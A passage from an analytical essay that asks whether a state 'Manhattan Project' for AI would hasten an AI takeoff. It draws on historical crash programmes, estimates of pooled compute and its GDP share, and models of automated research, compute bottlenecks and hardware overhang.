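Wartime forecasts give a rough idea of how much sooner the bomb arrived. In May 1941 an American review panel thought a bomb was impossible before 1945. The British expected one in about 1943, and Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, told Roosevelt in March 1942 that 1944 was possible if everyone hurried. In August 1944 Groves promised a uranium bomb by 1 August 1945, and the United States dropped it on Hiroshima five days after that date. So the largest research effort of the war produced a bomb at about the earliest date in the most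 cautious of these forecasts.

Other countries had access to much the same published physics. German scientists were little closer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the start, and the Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested its first in 1949. A gain of several years therefore seems likely, though there is no way to test how long the bomb would have taken without Groves.

### Where the jump came from

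The Trinity test released the energy of about 18,600 tons of TNT. The heaviest conventional bomb of the war, Britain's Grand Slam, exploded with the force of about 6.5 tons, so the power of a single bomb rose almost 3,000-fold in one step.

Physics, rather than the programme, determined the size of that step. Splitting one heavy nucleus releases about twenty million times as much energy as exploding one molecule of TNT. The test device held about six kilograms of plutonium, and the fission of roughly one kilogram accounts for the whole blast. Nobody could have approached that power gradually with a series of small atomic bombs, because in a piece of plutonium below a certain size, the critical mass, too many neutrons escape and the reaction dies out. A slower programme with less money would have taken longer to build a bomb, but the jump would have been about the same size.

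Engineering affected the yield. In autumn 1944 Los Alamos expected the first weapon to yield the equivalent of about 1,000 tons of TNT, and by spring 1945 it expected about 5,000. But even the lower figure is about 150 times the power of a Grand Slam bomb.

AI that does research helps to improve itself, and a state could speed that up by adding chips. An atomic bomb does not help anyone design the next one, so the state's money could not affect the size of the jump in this way. If AI were like the bomb, a state project would change the arrival date of takeoff but not its speed.

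The chain reaction was the closest thing to a takeoff in the bomb programme. Fermi's team measured k, the ratio of neutrons in one generation to neutrons in the generation before. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The returns parameter r plays a similar role in AI research. The physicists could measure k on small, safe assemblies before they built a large one, but nobody has found a comparable way to measure r.

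The size of the jump also depends on the measure. In March 1945 one night of conventional firebombing killed nearly 100,000 people in Tokyo. Explosive power per bomb leapt in July without a similar jump in the harm the air force could do in one night. Atomic bombs were also scarce at first. In August 1944 Groves forecast only one or two more uranium bombs by the end of 1945. Something similar could happen with AI if one model became far better at research but a chip shortage kept its owner from running many copies.

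### When a crash programme can work

Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, ask how anyone could tell that AGI was "a Manhattan Project away". They start with what they call a problem's surface area, which is how easily people can divide it into parts and work on them at the same time. A thousand extra researchers may not help if the next step is an idea that nobody has had yet, but more funding can speed up progress once a field has a list of well-defined sub-problems. They argue that the US government could have spent 40% of GDP on nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not had a bomb by 1935. By 1942 it had a roadmap, and spending 0.4% of GDP was enough to build the bomb.

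They use "runway" for the period when a field has such a roadmap but has not yet reached the goal. A state that recognises a field is on its runway can speed up the work, so that what would have taken more than a decade takes between three and a half years, as the atomic bomb did, and eight, as the moon landing did. In 2020 they thought AI had most likely not reached its runway, but that it might have if AGI required only making existing models larger.

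The Manhattan Project suggests that a crash programme can succeed with a flawed plan if it has a clear goal, several ways to reach it, and a quick way to measure progress on each. The 1942 plan was wrong in several important places: the centrifuge failed, a working barrier for gaseous diffusion did not yet exist, the plutonium gun could not work, and in 1943 Oppenheimer warned that a bomb would need three times as much material as earlier estimated. The project survived these errors because it met all three conditions. Progress was quick to measure because a plant's output of enriched uranium is easy to weigh.

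Levin and Maas propose six signs that a field has reached its runway:

- Researchers have a list of sub-problems that would add up to AGI if someone solved them all.
- They know how performance depends on inputs such as computing power and data.
- Progress depends more on equipment, which money can buy, than on rare insight.
- They can try several approaches to each obstacle at once.
- Experiments give results quickly.
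- Well-informed companies and governments behave as if they have found a way to spend vastly more.

AI in 2026 clearly shows the financial signs of a runway. In 2020 Levin and Maas saw evidence against a runway because no AI laboratory had even multibillion-dollar annual funding, although five technology companies had research budgets of over $10 billion. Companies now spend more than 0.4% of US GDP on AI, much of it on chips and data centres. They can also test many ideas in parallel, with AI agents writing the code.

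The signs that concern knowledge are weaker. Developers can predict fairly well how a model improves as they train it with more computing power, but r remains very uncertain. Results come quickly in programming and mathematics, and slowly in open-ended research. OpenAI has a target date for a fully automated researcher, but nobody has published a list of the sub-problems involved in building one.

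AI is probably on its runway, at least until takeoff starts. A crash programme could then bring that start forward, but the companies have already begun one. Levin and Maas roughly define a sprint as a programme with ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects, which would put it beyond the means of private firms. Ten times what the companies together spend today would be more than 4% of US GDP, ten times the Manhattan Project's share at its peak. A government could more easily reach ten times the spending of any one company, but it would still find it hard to add money on the scale that Groves did. It could more easily assert authority over the chips and people the companies already have.

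There may also be no runway. Levin and Maas describe a case in which AGI needs only one more idea, which takes almost no resources to apply, and existing hardware is already more than sufficient. State spending would have little effect on when somebody had that idea, but the takeoff after it could still be very fast because the chips would already be there.

### Apollo and the programmes that fell short

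The Apollo programme is the other standard example of success. Congress funded it in 1961, after the Soviet Union had put the first person into space, and Americans landed on the moon in July 1969. Stine finds that, besides a similar peak share of GDP, Apollo and the bomb project both responded to a threat that politicians took seriously, had a single goal that anyone could check, and had the government as their customer. American energy research after the 1973 oil crisis lacked these advantages. It had to make energy cleaner, cheaper and more secure at the same time, and to produce things that private buyers would want. Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* quotes researchers who make a similar point, that neither project depended on many people and firms adopting a range of new technologies.

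As a product, AI resembles energy more than the moon landing, because its value depends on millions of users. But a takeoff, like the moon landing, needs only one customer, since a laboratory whose AI improves AI can use the results itself. Success would be harder to recognise than a moon landing, which everyone could see, because experts may disagree for months about whether a system is an AGI.

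Apollo also shows that rapid progress can be followed by a plateau. The last crew left the moon in December 1972, and funding fell about as steeply as it had risen. Apollo's rockets had not lowered the cost of developing the next ones enough to keep the effort going without political support.

Two state programmes of the 1980s aimed at AI directly. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982, set out to build computers that would reason, converse and translate. Its engineers chose logic programming, in which people write down facts and rules and the machine derives the consequences. They built fast parallel machines, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that few customers wanted the special ones. The American defence research agency DARPA responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, promising a driverless military vehicle, an automated assistant for fighter pilots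 and a system to help manage naval battles. The programme produced useful components and some partial demonstrations, but nothing like general machine intelligence, and DARPA moved much of its attention to faster computers. Levin and Maas think DARPA wrongly believed that AI research was advanced enough for a large, concentrated effort to reach the goal quickly.

| Programme | Main goal | Total cost | Peak share of GDP | Result |
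|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | An atomic bomb | $22 billion (2008 dollars) | 0.4% | Bomb tested in 1945 |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | A crewed moon landing | $98 billion (2008 dollars) | 0.4% | First landing in 1969 |
| US energy research, 1974–2008 | Diverse, clean and marketable energy | $118 billion (2008 dollars) | 0.1% | Mixed; synthetic fuels programme closed in 1986 |
| Fifth Generation, 1982–92 | Reasoning computers | About $400 million at the time | Below 0.01% | Working prototypes, little use |
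| Strategic Computing, 1983–93 | Machine intelligence for the military | About $1 billion at the time | Below 0.01% | Components, no general intelligence |

The two AI programmes are weak evidence against a full-scale crash programme, because neither came close to being one. At about $100 million a year, Strategic Computing had less than a hundredth of the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP. But a hundred times the money probably wouldn't have helped. The approach that eventually worked, training large neural networks on huge amounts of data, needed far more computing power than anyone could buy in 1983, and neither programme was built around it. Officials also couldn't have found it simply by funding every method, as Groves's committee had done. The committee could compare methods by weighing the uranium each produced, but nobody could tell which of several poor AI systems was closest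 to intelligence.

A programme that starts too early may even delay its goal. AI funding fell in the late 1980s after a period of inflated promises. These two projects were part of that disappointment, though commercial failures probably mattered more.

Successes like the bomb and the moon landing also come to mind more easily than failures. Nobody calls for a new Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which failed, but in 2009 a bill in Congress proposed a "New Manhattan Project" for energy independence. Its seven goals, from efficient buildings to nuclear fusion, lacked the clear purpose that Stine credits to the original. The House rejected an amendment containing the plan by 256 votes to 172. Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union also had bomb programmes, and none of them produced a bomb during the war. Someone who predicts the effect of a state AI project from the Manhattan Project alone is generalising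 from an unusual success.

### Is the nuclear comparison misleading?

Some critics object to the nuclear comparison itself, not just the choice of example. Gibbons, who studies nuclear policy, thinks it has become the main way that officials talk about AI, ahead of dozens of other comparisons, such as electricity and the Industrial Revolution. She sees one important difference in how the harm comes about. A president who orders a nuclear launch causes the deaths directly, whereas the head of an AI company releases a model that other people later use to attack computer networks or make biological weapons. She quotes two other experts who argue that nuclear weapons have no counterpart to the public release of a capability that anyone can use and improve. She wants the government to have more time to deal with such threats.

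This is a good objection to treating today's AI companies as bomb-makers, but it is weaker against a Manhattan-style project, because a secret state programme would presumably not release its best model to the public. A takeoff would also happen mostly inside the laboratory, before any release. The relevant comparison for speed is between the two research programmes, and it can hold even if their products do harm in completely different ways.

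The historian Adam Tooze argues in *Against historic normalization* (2026) that people reach for historical parallels because they know how those stories ended, and the nuclear arms race ended without a nuclear war. He thinks the parallel hides how new the present situation is. Scientists and officials ran the bomb project, while "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering" fuel today's technology. In *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* (2026), an Arabic version of his Financial Times column, he adds that AI grew out of the business of search engines and advertising. He also notes that the first atomic bombs could destroy cities, and that the danger to civilisations came only with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s.

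An opinion piece in the South China Morning Post on the Genesis Mission describes the American state as a "mere tenant" of technology that it once would have owned. In the Manhattan Project, by contrast, DuPont built and ran the plutonium works for its costs plus one dollar, gave the government the patents and promised to leave the bomb business after the war. Investors in a trillion-dollar AI company probably wouldn't accept those terms.

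Tooze objects to the political economy of the present race, but a Manhattan Project for AI is a proposal to change it by putting the government in command of the laboratories. Private firms also did most of the building in the 1940s, so the presence of companies does not by itself invalidate the comparison. His remark about the hydrogen bomb makes the comparison more useful, because it separates the first success from the more dangerous step after it. Oppenheimer let the physicist Edward Teller work on a hydrogen bomb during the war, but it was always a distant second priority, and the United States did not test a full-scale one until 1952, seven years after the first fission bomb. A fission bomb served as its detonator, but people still had to do all the design work, whereas after AGI, AI could do much of the work on the next step.

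Tooze's point about finance is harder to answer. He cites a colleague's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. Groves could cancel the centrifuge and abandon the plutonium gun without worrying about shareholders. A state that took over AI in 2026 would be running an industry on which much of the stock market depends, and any decision to wait or to drop a line of research could wipe out a good deal of private wealth.

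## Pooling computing power in one project

The Manhattan Project had to build most of the factories it needed, whereas a state AI project could take over chips that private companies have already installed. Pooling those chips might affect the likelihood of a fast takeoff more than public money would.

### Epoch AI's estimate

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated how large a training run such a project could carry out by the end of 2027. In their scenario, the US government starts the project, consolidates private AI resources, and spends as large a share of GDP on compute as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme took at its peak. They assume ample political support and focus mainly on physical limits.

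By their figures, the Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of GDP, which would be about $122 billion a year now. Spending in the Apollo years peaked at 0.8%, or about $244 billion. That is twice Stine's share for Apollo because it covers all of NASA. Berg and Ho suppose that the project spends the larger sum every year for three years, then uses all the chips for a single training run of 100 days:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3^2) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar × 100 days × 24 hours × 3,600 seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

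A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The 0.8 is the share of the money spent on hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, assuming a dollar buys 30% more computing speed each year. The 2.2 × 10^10 is the speed a dollar buys with Nvidia's H100, the chip researchers use as a standard unit. Chips reach only about 40% of their theoretical speed during training, so the formula multiplies by 0.4. The final 2 is there because developers can double the speed by training with less precise numbers.

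Berg and Ho checked this by extrapolating Nvidia's sales. They valued the AI hardware in the United States in mid-2025 at about $99 billion and expected companies to add about $230 billion a year. That would equal 27 million H100s, which they estimated could perform around 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. Using the factors of 0.4 and 2 from the formula above gives about 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP, closer to their headline figure of 2 × 10^29.

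A training run of that size would be about 500 times as large as xAI's Grok 3 run, the largest before it, and 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. Training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 500-fold increase would take four and a half years, until the end of 2029, so the project would be two years ahead of the trend.

Berg and Ho put the power requirement at 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average of 5.7. They think the government could secure this much power, because companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027 and the Defense Production Act would let the project go ahead of other buyers. But their estimate looks too low, because they seem to assume that chips working at 40% of their theoretical speed draw only 40% of their full power, when busy chips draw most of it. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use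 most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity for the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. At that ratio, the equivalent of 27 million H100s would need 30 gigawatts, or about 15 if chips became 40% more efficient in each of the next two years. One site could hardly supply that by 2027, so the project would probably have to spread the run over several.

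### What consolidation contributes

Most of the two-year gain comes from putting the chips under one organisation and using them for one training run. Very little comes from extra money. Berg and Ho point out that the project's wartime-scale budget of $244 billion a year was roughly what Nvidia's American customers were on course to spend anyway.

At the old rate of fourfold growth a year, compute grows by a factor of 16 in two years. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone would multiply the largest project's compute by 4 to 5, even if the project devoted no larger a share of its chips to its biggest run than companies do. This follows if the largest developer has between a fifth and a quarter of the total compute. The increase would equal 12 to about 14 months of growth at the old rate. The remaining factor of 3 or 4 needed to reach 16 would have to come from using more of the pool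 for a single run.

Using pooled chips for a bigger training run matters less for takeoff than for the size of the model. The run produces a better model once, but the feedback loop of AI improving AI also needs chips every day to run AI researchers and their experiments. A project can't use the same chips for training and for this research at the same time.

### Private spending has overtaken the analogy

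How far companies have passed the Manhattan Project's share of GDP depends on what counts as AI spending. Newspapers most often quote the capital budgets of the largest cloud companies, or "hyperscalers". Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) warn in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that these budgets include spending unrelated to AI, and may also leave out some AI infrastructure because the companies increasingly lease data centres.

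Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) corrects for some of this. The bank's economists estimate that AI investment in the United States will reach $581 billion in 2026, about $200 billion less than the hyperscalers' budgets would imply, because part of those budgets goes abroad or to other uses.

Using a stricter measure, *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) estimates that AI data centres, computers and networking equipment cost about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter. For computers, Epoch AI counts only spending above the 2015 to 2022 trend. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) uses a broader set of official statistics, in which spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings reached 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter, compared with an average of 1.3%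 from 2009 to 2024.

| Spending | Period | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Peak year | 0.4% |
| NASA in the Apollo years | Peak year | 0.8% |
| AI infrastructure, strict measure (Juniewicz) | First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% |
| Computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings, above the earlier average (Klein) | Third quarter of 2026 | 1.2% |
| AI investment in the United States (Goldman Sachs) | 2026 | 1.8% |
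| AI capital spending worldwide, compared with US GDP (Epoch AI) | 2026 | About 3% |

Even the strictest estimate equals NASA's peak share, and it covers the start of a year when spending rose quickly. Goldman Sachs expects spending to reach 2.5% of GDP in 2027. The research firm TrendForce expects nine large American and Chinese cloud companies to spend a combined total of more than $1.5 trillion that year, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. In one scenario from a Brookings paper, American spending on AI infrastructure averages 3.63% of GDP through 2032, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026).

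If the government now added the Manhattan Project's peak share, about $125 billion a year, American AI investment would rise by around a fifth. The world's stock of AI chips has been tripling each year, so a fifth more chips equals about two months of ordinary growth. Even this overstates the gain, because chips are scarce and some of the government's money would push up their price. Epoch AI found that the hourly price of renting one had already risen by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

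The companies may also have bought Berg and Ho's 27 million chips already. About 16 million H100 equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expected the stock to roughly triple again in 2026, to 48 million. If the American share of chips is similar to the American share of this year's AI investment, 58%, the United States has about 28 million now. This rough calculation suggests that the hardware for a national project exists a year earlier than planned, though it is divided among many owners.

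### Who has the chips

Epoch AI's tentative estimates for the end of 2025 show how widely the chips are spread among the five American developers with the most compute.

| Developer | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | Probably at least 1 million |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million |
| Google DeepMind | Slightly under half of Google's 4 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Perhaps half of Meta's 2.3 million |
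| World total in operation | About 16 million |

Together, the five had a little over 6 million, well under half of the world total. OpenAI had between 10% and 15%. Most of the rest served cloud customers, smaller developers and people running openly available models, or ranked posts and ads on social media.

Merging the five would therefore have given one project about 3.7 times OpenAI's compute. If the government had commandeered every AI chip in the United States, the project might have had 9 million, between five and six times OpenAI's total. Berg and Ho's factor of 4 to 5 fits the newer data fairly well, and pooling would add far more compute than wartime money, which would add a fifth.

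Differences between chips could reduce the usable gain from pooling. The pool would contain Nvidia chips, Google's own chips and Amazon's, and engineers would have to adapt software before one program could use them all. The labs also use many of their chips to answer customers' questions. If a state project turned these over to research, its research compute would rise by more than the merger alone implies. But revenue from customers helps to pay for new chips, and Anthropic's annualised revenue alone grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A government that cut off the customers would have to replace this money, so a large budget might do more to sustain the existing build-out than to enlarge it.

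The gain from pooling is also likely to shrink, because compute is already becoming concentrated in the leading companies. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year and Anthropic's probably faster, while the world's has tripled each year. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies that together start with 20% of the world's compute and keep up such a difference in growth have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. Anthropic has also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, from its competitor xAI. If two equal companies together held 80% of the world's chips, a project that seized every chip would have only two and a half times what each company already had.

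### Five labs become one

The simple feedback model shows roughly what a merger would do to a takeoff. Once AI does the research, research input is proportional to the number of chips, C, multiplied by the software level, S. With λ for the effect of extra research and β for the growing difficulty of improvements, this gives:

growth rate of software = k × C^λ × S^(λ−β)

Suppose five labs have equal numbers of chips, AI has just taken over their research, and each lab alone would complete a takeoff in 12 months. The government then merges them, which multiplies C by 5. If λ is 0.5, software grows 5^0.5, or about 2.2, times as fast at every level, so the takeoff lasts about 5.4 months instead of 12.

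The length of the takeoff depends a lot on λ. The takeoff lasts 7.4 months if λ is 0.3 and 3.3 months if it is 0.8. If λ is again 0.5 but the gain is 3.7-fold, as OpenAI would have got from the real merger, the takeoff lasts 6.2 months.

The merger does not change r, which equals λ/β, because neither exponent depends on the number of chips. Pooling therefore shortens a takeoff but does not turn slowing growth into accelerating growth. If r is 0.8, the growth rate falls over time, and with λ at 0.5, each doubling of software lowers it by about 8%, with or without the merger. The merged project starts out growing 2.2 times as fast as a single lab, but after about nine doublings its growth rate has fallen to where the single lab's began.

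A fading process can still be quick, though. After the merger, a takeoff that would have taken two years takes under 11 months.

The same result about r holds in a more detailed model in Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which separates two ways in which AI helps research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research AI gets out of each chip on those tasks. Acceleration sustains itself only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks. The conditions for self-sustaining acceleration don't include the number of chips or the number of human researchers.

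Tadepalli's central estimate of the returns to efficiency is 1.07. Anything above 1 is enough, but the 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52. His central estimate of the returns to capability is higher, at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations, but he warns against reading that figure as a probability.

In his model, a merger could also raise research capacity more than buying chips would. Suppose AI can do half of a lab's research tasks and supplies as much labour as its staff. With five times as many chips and no new staff, the lab's research capacity rises only about 1.8-fold at his central value for how easily tasks substitute for each other, because human work becomes the constraint. Merging five such labs multiplies both chips and staff by five, so research capacity rises fivefold. This difference disappears once AI can do all the research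 tasks, so it matters most for a project that begins before takeoff.

### When the labs already learn from each other

The factor of 2.2 is a maximum because it would apply only if the five labs had worked in complete isolation. They publish some results, hire each other's researchers and study each other's products, so a merger would give each lab fewer new discoveries.

If each lab already benefits from a fraction, f, of the research that the other four do, its effective research input is 1 + 4f instead of 1, and the merger raises it to 5. The results below assume that λ is still 0.5 and that takeoff would last 12 months without a merger.

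| Share of rivals' research each lab already uses | Rise in effective research input | Length of takeoff after the merger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5-fold | 5.4 months |
| A quarter | 2.5-fold | 7.6 months |
| Half | 1.7-fold | 9.3 months |
| All | None | 12 months |

A merger achieves little if ideas leak quickly. Probably less than half of the research at today's labs leaks, since they keep their best methods secret and almost never publish failures. But even a quarter leaking would remove a good part of the gain from merging. The table also leaves out the merged project's losses from bureaucracy or the end of competition, which could cancel more of the gain.

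### Does research need more chips?

All these calculations assume that compute limits automated research. If it doesn't, pooling would speed up takeoff less than calculated. If compute limits research severely, a takeoff on a fixed stock of chips would soon slow down, and the size of the stock would matter a lot.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour rises 3.5-fold and compute stays the same, the pace only doubles. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa also guessed that research as a whole would go twice as fast when researchers' own productivity had risen about 3.5 times.

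Tadepalli applied the formula to METR's finding that AI accounts for about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. When AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to buy more chips for their experiments. Once he counts those chips separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but that did not rule out growth in chips for experiments. If Tadepalli is right, a project that suddenly got several times as many chips for experiments would speed up noticeably even if its AI didn't improve.

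The formula still allows unlimited acceleration, because enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. A stricter view is that labour can't fully replace compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a standard economic model to explain this view, in which a number called ρ measures how easily one input can replace another. If ρ is below zero and the stock of chips is fixed, even an infinite supply of brilliant AI researchers can't raise the speed of progress above a certain maximum. With equal weights on labour and compute, that maximum is 2^(−1/ρ) times the present speed.

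| ρ | Maximum speed with a fixed stock of chips |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's |
| −0.5 | 4 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | No maximum |

Economists' estimates for other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15. If the estimate of −0.4 for American manufacturing applied to AI, progress would be limited to about six times its present speed, and would slow further as discoveries became harder.

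Forethought gives several reasons to doubt that numbers from factories apply to AI. The numbers come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, whereas a takeoff would change it by many powers of ten. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of workers becoming cleverer or thinking faster. Eight AI researchers in a survey guessed that a lab would progress six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one. Better algorithms can also reduce the compute an AI lab needs for each experiment, and halving it would let the same chips run twice as many experiments.

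A sceptic can answer that small experiments are not enough, because some methods work on small models and fail on large ones. The number of experiments near the size of the largest models would then limit progress, and better algorithms don't increase that number if the largest models keep growing too. But the world's capacity for such experiments has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips, yet software kept improving. That seems like good evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck. It is weaker evidence against a milder version, because total compute and the number of researchers were both rising fast.

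Whitfill and Wu got conflicting results because the price of compute relative to researchers' wages fell under one of their measures and rose under the other. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if labour can easily replace compute and 0 if it can't replace it at all. When they counted all research compute, the estimate was 2.58. Chips had become cheaper relative to wages and labs bought more of them per researcher, which looks like substitution. When they counted near-frontier experiments, the estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0. These experiments had become more expensive relative to wages and labs still spent more on them, which looks like a need for both labour and compute.

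Both estimates are weak evidence because they come from only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, because they had a figure only for OpenAI in 2024.

More recent evidence suggests that no bottleneck is imminent. Lorica reports that METR found none at Anthropic that would obviously stop further acceleration over the next year, and Mowshowitz reports that it found no strongly diminishing returns. But Anthropic's compute was growing very quickly at the time, so these findings are weak evidence about a lab whose supply is fixed. In a three-month takeoff the supply would be nearly fixed, since even a stock of chips that triples every year grows by only about a third in that time.

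Forethought thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. If so, the shortage of chips would hardly affect the early part of a takeoff but could stop it later. The note gives a 10% to 40% chance of a very large software explosion, in which a year of software progress on existing hardware is equivalent to at least a 100,000-fold increase in training compute. That wide range seems reasonable given the evidence.

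Pooling is more powerful in one respect when there is a bottleneck, because the maximum speed in this model is proportional to the number of chips. If one lab could never exceed 32 times today's pace, pooling five labs' chips would raise the limit to as much as 160 times. Growth would still level off, but at a higher speed. So a state project might make the most difference if a shortage of chips would limit a private takeoff.

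A merged project would also have to use its chips well. It can run more near-frontier experiments only if its research compute grows faster than its largest training run. If it keeps its models the same size, it can run five times as many experiments. If it makes its models five times as large, it can run no more than before, and if it puts nearly all its compute into a run 500 times as large as Grok 3's, it can run hardly any. That 500-fold run would be two years ahead of the trend in training runs, but it could slow the research that follows.

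### Experiments that have to wait their turn

Extra chips let a lab run more experiments at once, but some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Before a very large training run, developers test their methods on progressively larger models, because a mistake at full scale would waste months. Berg and Ho say this is one reason their estimate might be too optimistic. They mention that GPT-4.5 took longer and needed much more human work than expected, perhaps partly for this reason.

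Training has the same limit, because each step starts from the result of the previous one. More chips can make each step faster, but only up to a point. If a takeoff needed three successive training runs of 100 days each, it would take at least 300 days, no matter how many chips were available for other work.

In the merger example, suppose that 3 of the 12 months consist of experiments that have to run in sequence and that extra chips can't shorten. The merger reduces the other 9 months to 4, so the takeoff lasts 7 months instead of 5.4. If half of the 12 months are sequential, it lasts 8.7 months. AI researchers could shorten the sequence by improving software, for example by making small experiments a more reliable guide to large ones, but a government can't shorten it by seizing more data centres.

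## Early programmes, late crash programmes and unused capacity

A government could pool its country's chips years before AI can do AI research, or wait until AI can. Even if both programmes end up with the same number of chips, the takeoffs would probably differ, because the late programme adds a large stock of chips all at once, while the early one has mostly grown before takeoff starts.

Researchers call such a stock an overhang, meaning capacity that AI developers are not yet using but could add suddenly.

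### Why spare hardware makes a takeoff sharper

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, began with a prediction common at the time that computers as powerful as a human brain would soon be cheap, and that human-level AI would follow within two decades. Critics replied that people could have powerful computers and still not know how to write the software. Shulman and Sandberg asked how an intelligence explosion would go under each view.

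If hardware is the limit, researchers build the first human-level AI on about the largest computer they can afford. They have no spare computers for more copies, so at first the intelligence explosion can go only as fast as hardware grows. If software is the limit, computers keep improving for years before researchers find the last missing idea. Once they do, existing computers can run a great many copies of the new AI almost at once. Sandberg concluded in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), that human-level AI should lead to a gradual explosion if it arrives early and a sharp one if it arrives late.

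Sandberg leaned towards software as the limit, because computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. That evidence weakened over the following decade, as large neural networks began to work well once developers could afford to train them. Today's AI therefore fits the hardware-limited case better. A late state project could still produce the sharp case by bringing in chips that the leading developer couldn't get itself.

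*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) also predicts gradual change, but bases this on how people develop technology. A slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build than the best one, so somebody usually builds it first, and a slightly worse AGI would already transform the world. Sudden jumps tend to happen in qualities that nobody was trying to improve. Evolution never selected chimpanzees for engineering, for example, so the leap in engineering ability from chimpanzees to humans is weak evidence about companies that deliberately make AI more useful every year. If Christiano is right, a surge of money should matter less after years of steady investment, because the earlier investment will already have produced the easy gains.

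Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long expected a fast takeoff, answered the essay point by point in a published transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He accepted that a slightly worse version usually exists first, but not that it has much effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it almost could, but it was useless as a source of power. One of his illustrative stories amounts to a late crash programme inside one company. An AI helps to build a better AI, and its excited developers give it ten times as much computing time, which produces a far more general system.

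Events have favoured Christiano on investment. Companies put hundreds of billions of dollars into moderately useful AI well before it could do AI research by itself. A company that already uses nearly every chip it can get is unlikely to find ten times as many when AI starts to look more promising, but a government could find several times as many by taking them from other companies.

### Davidson's model

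Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, turned these ideas into a model for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The model's central quantity is effective compute, the compute used in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Davidson defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. Much of that period comes before AI can fully replace human AI researchers, so it starts earlier than a takeoff measured from automated research to superintelligence. He guessed that the step from AGI to superintelligence would take less than a year.

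His best guess was that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, though he found anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. Developers can increase effective compute with better software, cheaper chips or more spending on the largest training run. Spending on the run can grow because the world buys more chips or because the run uses a larger share of them.

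The largest training run's share of the world's computing power matters most for the timing of a state programme. Davidson assumed that the world "wakes up" to AI's potential when AI could readily automate 6% of tasks, and that this share then triples each year until it reaches a ceiling. In 2023 he thought the share could still grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but that by 2030 it could grow only by a further factor of 10 to 100. Without any help from AI, the largest run's effective compute would grow about fivefold a year while the share was rising and about 2.5-fold a year afterwards.

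| Version of the model | Time from 20% to 100% automation |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, no help from AI | 8 years |
| Full model with Davidson's best guesses | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 simulations | 3 years |
| Median if AGI needs far less training compute | 1.7 years |

A rising share can carry AI across a small gap very quickly. With a 10,000-fold gap, a tenfold rise in the share leaves a factor of 1,000, and the crossing takes about eight years without AI's help. With a 100-fold gap, the same rise leaves only a factor of ten, and the crossing takes two or three years. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post about the draft, Davidson wrote that this mechanism plays a central role in takeoffs shorter than a year. A government could order the same rise through a Manhattan-style project. An early project would bring the share near its ceiling before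 the crossing began, while a late one would raise it sharply partway through.

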